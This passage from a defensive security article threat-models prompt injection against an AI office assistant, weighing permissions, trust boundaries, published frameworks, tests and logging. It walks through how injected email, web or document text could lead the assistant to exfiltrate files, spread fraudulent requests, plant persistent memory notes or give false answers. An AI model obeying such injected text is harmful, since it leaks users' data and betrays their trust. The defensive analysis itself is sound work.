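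A more serious objection is that the assumption rules out useful products. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 21 kinds of defence and concluded that every preventive one significantly reduces usability. That conclusion is too sweeping, because they judged usability rather than measuring it, and they rated the impact of programmable policies from low to high depending on the policy. Strict controls can also push employees towards tools with less oversight if they obstruct legitimate work, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns.

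If injection is expected, the application's owner has to identify the worst outcome and decide whether to accept it, but doesn't have to rule out every failure. Most companies could accept a false summary of a newsletter, but not an unattended payment to a stranger. Some products that people want, such as an assistant that deals with any email by itself, will fail this test. It is hard to say whether they would be worth the risk, because nobody knows how often criminals would attack them.

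### What the office assistant has to protect, and from whom

Suppose the office assistant can read the employee's mail, search the company's documents, save notes, open web pages and send email, all through her account. Its answers can include images and links.

The application's most obvious assets are the user's mailbox, the files she can open, the saved notes and the current conversation. Her name is also an asset because colleagues will trust a message from her account. Her judgement is another, because she can approve payments and may rely on a summary when she does. The code should keep her login tokens outside the context window so that the model can't reveal them.

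The next step is to list everyone who can write text that the model reads:

| Text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows her address |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| Company documents | Colleagues, and suppliers whose files the company stores |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's maker, and whoever supplies its data |
| Saved notes | The assistant, drawing on any of the text above |
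| The employee's request | The employee, and the author of anything she pastes in |
| System prompt | The developer |

Only the system prompt and the words she types herself are reliably free of text from outsiders. A saved note may repeat a stranger's email, even though the notes look internal.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. A stranger's text crosses one when it enters the context window. The model's output crosses another when it becomes a tool call, because code with the employee's permissions then acts on words the stranger may have influenced. Other boundaries lie between sessions, between the company and the internet, and between the assistant's answer and the employee, who can do things the assistant can't.

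There are four ways out of the company: web requests, images that load automatically, links that she clicks, and email.

### From a stranger's text to a harmful action

OpenAI advises teams to trace each path from untrusted text to a serious effect and find the independent boundary that limits it. A boundary is independent if it holds even when the model is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. In the office assistant, the text could arrive in an email, a web page or a supplier's PDF, and lead to any of these:

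- Web theft: the assistant finds a contract and opens an address on the attacker's site that contains its text.
- Display theft: the assistant puts that address in its answer, where the browser loads it as an image or the employee clicks it.
- Email theft: the assistant emails the contract to the attacker.
- Spread: the assistant sends a colleague a fraudulent request in the employee's name, or instructions for the colleague's own assistant.
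- Planted note: the assistant saves the instructions, which then take effect in later sessions.
- Remote orders: the assistant keeps checking a web page for new instructions.
- False answer: the assistant misreports what it read, and the employee acts on it, perhaps by paying a fake invoice.

The table changes one permission at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | What it closes | What stays open | Function lost |
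|---|---|---|---|
| Open no web pages | Web theft, remote orders from a page, injections in pages | Display and email theft, spread, planted notes, false answers | Current information from the web |
| Show no outside images or clickable links | Display theft | Web and email theft, and all the other paths | Pictures and one-click sources |
| Email only colleagues | Email theft by an outsider | Spread inside the company, web and display theft | Replies to customers and suppliers |
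| Draft emails but never send them | Email theft and spread, unless she sends a bad draft herself | Web and display theft, planted notes, false answers | Unattended replies |
| Save no notes | Planted notes | Every attack within one session, and emails that a later search retrieves | Remembered preferences and tasks |
| Search no documents | Theft of files from the document store | Theft of mail, notes and conversations | Finding and quoting files |
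| Read mail only from known contacts | Injections in strangers' mail | Web pages, suppliers' PDFs, and contacts whose accounts or assistants are compromised | Summaries of new customers' mail |

No single change stops all theft, but the developer can stop it by combining three. The assistant cannot open web pages, it cannot display outside images or links, and only the employee can send the drafts it writes. The assistant can still read everything and find any file she can open. It could still give her a false answer, and she could still send a draft without noticing a confidential paragraph in it.

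OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For the original assistant, that would be the theft of every file the employee can open. After the three changes, it would be a false answer on her screen or a false note in the assistant's memory.

The developer could instead vary the permissions during a task. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If P(i) is the set of actions that party i may take, and S is the set of parties whose text is in the context window, the assistant may take only the actions in

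⋂ P(i), for all i in S.

A stranger has no right to open the company's files, so the assistant couldn't search them after reading a stranger's email. It could still summarise the email, but it couldn't answer a new customer's question from an internal price list unless the employee approved the search. The rule also has to cover text saved to memory. If the assistant saves a note based on the email and the code doesn't record the source, the assistant will have its full privileges when it reads the stranger's instructions the next day.

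### When the attacker is a customer

Now suppose the developer sells the assistant to many companies, and an attacker opens an account. The attacker wants information that belongs to the developer or to other customers, and can read it directly in the assistant's answers, so blocking images, web requests and outgoing mail would not stop the leak.

| What the customer wants | Useful controls | What the customer can still get |
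|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Keep passwords and access rules out of it | Its wording and the names of the tools |
| Documents behind retrieval | Check permissions before the search, and keep customers' data apart | Everything the account may read, possibly in bulk |
| A copy of the model's behaviour | Usage limits, account checks, monitoring of traffic across accounts | Enough answers to train on, if the attacker avoids detection |

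According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, OWASP's advice not to treat the system prompt as a secret now covers all hidden text in the context window, including tool descriptions and policies. The article also warns that if a service doesn't properly separate customers' data in its search system, one customer may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents, even when the service checks who is logged in.

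OWASP recommends limiting requests from each source to make the model harder to copy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. At a hypothetical limit of 200 requests a day, one account would need 750 days to make 150,000 exchanges, about the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. With 1,000 accounts, it would take 18 hours. Limits per account are of little use unless the provider can also recognise accounts that are working together.

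The stranger who sends a malicious email may also be a customer, who used a paid account to test and refine the email before sending it to another company. The second company's logs would contain none of the failed attempts.

### Why the chances of each stage can't simply be multiplied

A team might test each stage of an attack separately and multiply the success rates to estimate the risk of the whole chain. This works only if success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Brodt and colleagues point out that attackers can merge stages, and that an injected message can also contain a jailbreak. In the office assistant, one email may have to pass a filter, then make the model search for a contract and send the text out. Wording that the model mistakes for the employee's own request would probably help with both the search and sending the text.

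The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of attackers' messages suit this assistant well and have a 90% chance of passing each of three stages. The other 90% of messages have only a 10% chance at each stage. If the team tests any one stage on all the messages, the share that pass is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Multiplying the three stages gives 0.18³, or about 0.6%. But the share of messages that pass all three is

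0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4%, nearly 13 times as high. The correct product uses the chance of passing each stage among messages that have passed the earlier ones:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) = 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.82 ≈ 0.074.

The pass rate rises from 18% at the first stage to 50% and then 82% because most of the weak messages fail at that first stage. An attacker who tests messages privately and sends only a well-suited one has a 73% chance of completing the chain.

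Correlation can also work against the attacker. A message with instructions for every stage may be longer and easier for a filter to spot. In that case, multiplying the success rates of the stages would overstate the risk. The team can find out only by testing the whole chain.

Correlation affects the choice of defences too. A second filter built on a similar model may miss the same messages as the first. Brodt and colleagues warn of such correlated failures in systems that require several agents to agree before acting. A block on outgoing traffic fails for other reasons, such as a configuration mistake. If it failed 2% of the time regardless of the message's wording, it would reduce the 7.4% in the example to about 0.15%. The failures would no longer be independent if the agent could edit the block's settings.

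### What the published frameworks contribute

A team can start its list of threats with the OWASP (2026) Top 10 for LLM Applications. The latest edition, published in August, ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. Invicti, a security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare,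 if the databases recorded the resulting theft instead of the injection, or if providers quietly fixed their hosted services. Invicti's claim that the low count means the defences are working is therefore unproven.

Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the list in the vote but near the top in the incident data. The category includes ordinary model errors, so its rank doesn't measure attacks. The gap still suggests that teams pay too little attention to the consequences of false answers, the only harm that remained under every change to the office assistant's permissions.

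OWASP recognises some links between risks, such as leaked hidden text making other attacks easier. It also publishes a separate list for agents, which covers models that use tools and keep memories. But a ranked list doesn't show how an attack could move through a particular product. A team could review document search under one heading and email under another without noticing that together they allow data theft.

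MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is better suited to modelling sequences of steps. It groups attackers' techniques by the goals they serve and links them to case studies and countermeasures. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on the agent OpenClaw as a flow and identify the techniques that attackers depended on. Those techniques are natural places to interrupt an attack. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes a field that grades the evidence for each technique, in which "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. A team can use this field to avoid treating a technique shown only in research as a common attack.

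The ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in version 5.4.0, according to the reference page *MITRE ATLAS*. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the total of 84 to November 2025 and reports that the February 2026 version added more, so a team should record which version it used. ATLAS doesn't show which permissions in the team's own application would let an attacker move from one technique to the next.

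AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on machine learning by features such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. These terms help a team describe the stranger and the customer consistently, but they don't show what either could do after an injection. OWASP's list includes a mapping to two other NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which is useful for companies that already base their risk management on them.

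Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the only one of these frameworks that amounts to a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without sending any data out.

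Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant can remove [A] by reading only mail from trusted senders, or remove [B] by working without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. It can restrict [C] by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

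The rule's main weakness against chained attacks is that it covers only one session of one agent. Limiting messages to trusted recipients doesn't stop a worm that spreads between colleagues' assistants, and accepting them only from trusted senders doesn't help if a sender's assistant is already infected. Memory can also carry an attack between sessions that each obey the rule. Suppose the office assistant reads a malicious web page in a session without private data and saves a note from it. The next day it works with private files and its email tool, but no new outside text. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the note brings the attacker's instructions into the second session. To prevent this, the team has to count such notes as untrustworthy input.

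Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false answers, that users may approve warnings blindly, and that some background agents can't stop to ask a person. Meta's claim that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of attacks is therefore too strong for designs that depend on human approval.

### Tests and logs that could prove the threat model wrong

David C advises considering an attacker with direct access to the tools. A simple first test based on this advice is to replace the model with a script that requests the most harmful tool calls the team can think of. If a call succeeds, an injection might cause it. The test doesn't depend on finding wording that fools the model, so a new model version can't invalidate it.

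The team also needs tests with the real model, because a script can't show how the assistant would mislead an employee. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, putting harmful instructions inside otherwise useful text, and following the attempt to the affected system to check whether the boundary held. MITRE (2026) has developed scripts that simulate prompt injection against company chatbots and let the tester change the model.

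For the restricted office assistant, the tests and logs should look for evidence against particular claims:

| Claim in the threat model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Documents leave only in mail that the employee sends | A unique code planted in a fake contract appears in other outgoing traffic |
| Employees catch dangerous drafts | In a drill, they send drafts with the wrong recipient or a confidential paragraph |
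| The assistant never sends mail itself | The mail server records a message that no person sent |
| Stored notes always carry their source | A note repeats a test email but has no label |
| Customers can't reach each other's files | A test account's answer changes when another customer's file changes |

A planted code, or canary token, is strong evidence of a leak when it turns up, but its absence is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the model could have encoded the text or spelled it out through its choice of web addresses.

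David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes, along with its tool calls. Failed calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker may need several attempts to get an injection right. OpenAI's narrower minimum covers who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context, each action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. OpenAI also advises removing or minimising sensitive content.

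A fuller log makes it easier to prove that an injection caused an incident, but it also creates another store of private mail, so the threat model has to include the log as an asset. If an agent reads the log to look for attacks, the log is also a source of untrusted text.

The records should list attempts that a boundary blocked separately from effects that went through. A blocked attempt shows that the boundary worked, but it may also mean that the model followed an attacker's instructions. If an effect went through, stopping the agent may not be enough because, according to OpenAI, a token already issued to another service can stay valid after the task ends. A drill should therefore check that the team can revoke access as well as stop the agent.

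The threat model can also become outdated without an attack. An update may let a read-only tool write data, and OpenAI recommends keeping such new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. If the office assistant gained a calendar tool, for example, the team would need to check who could read the events it created, because an attacker might be among them.
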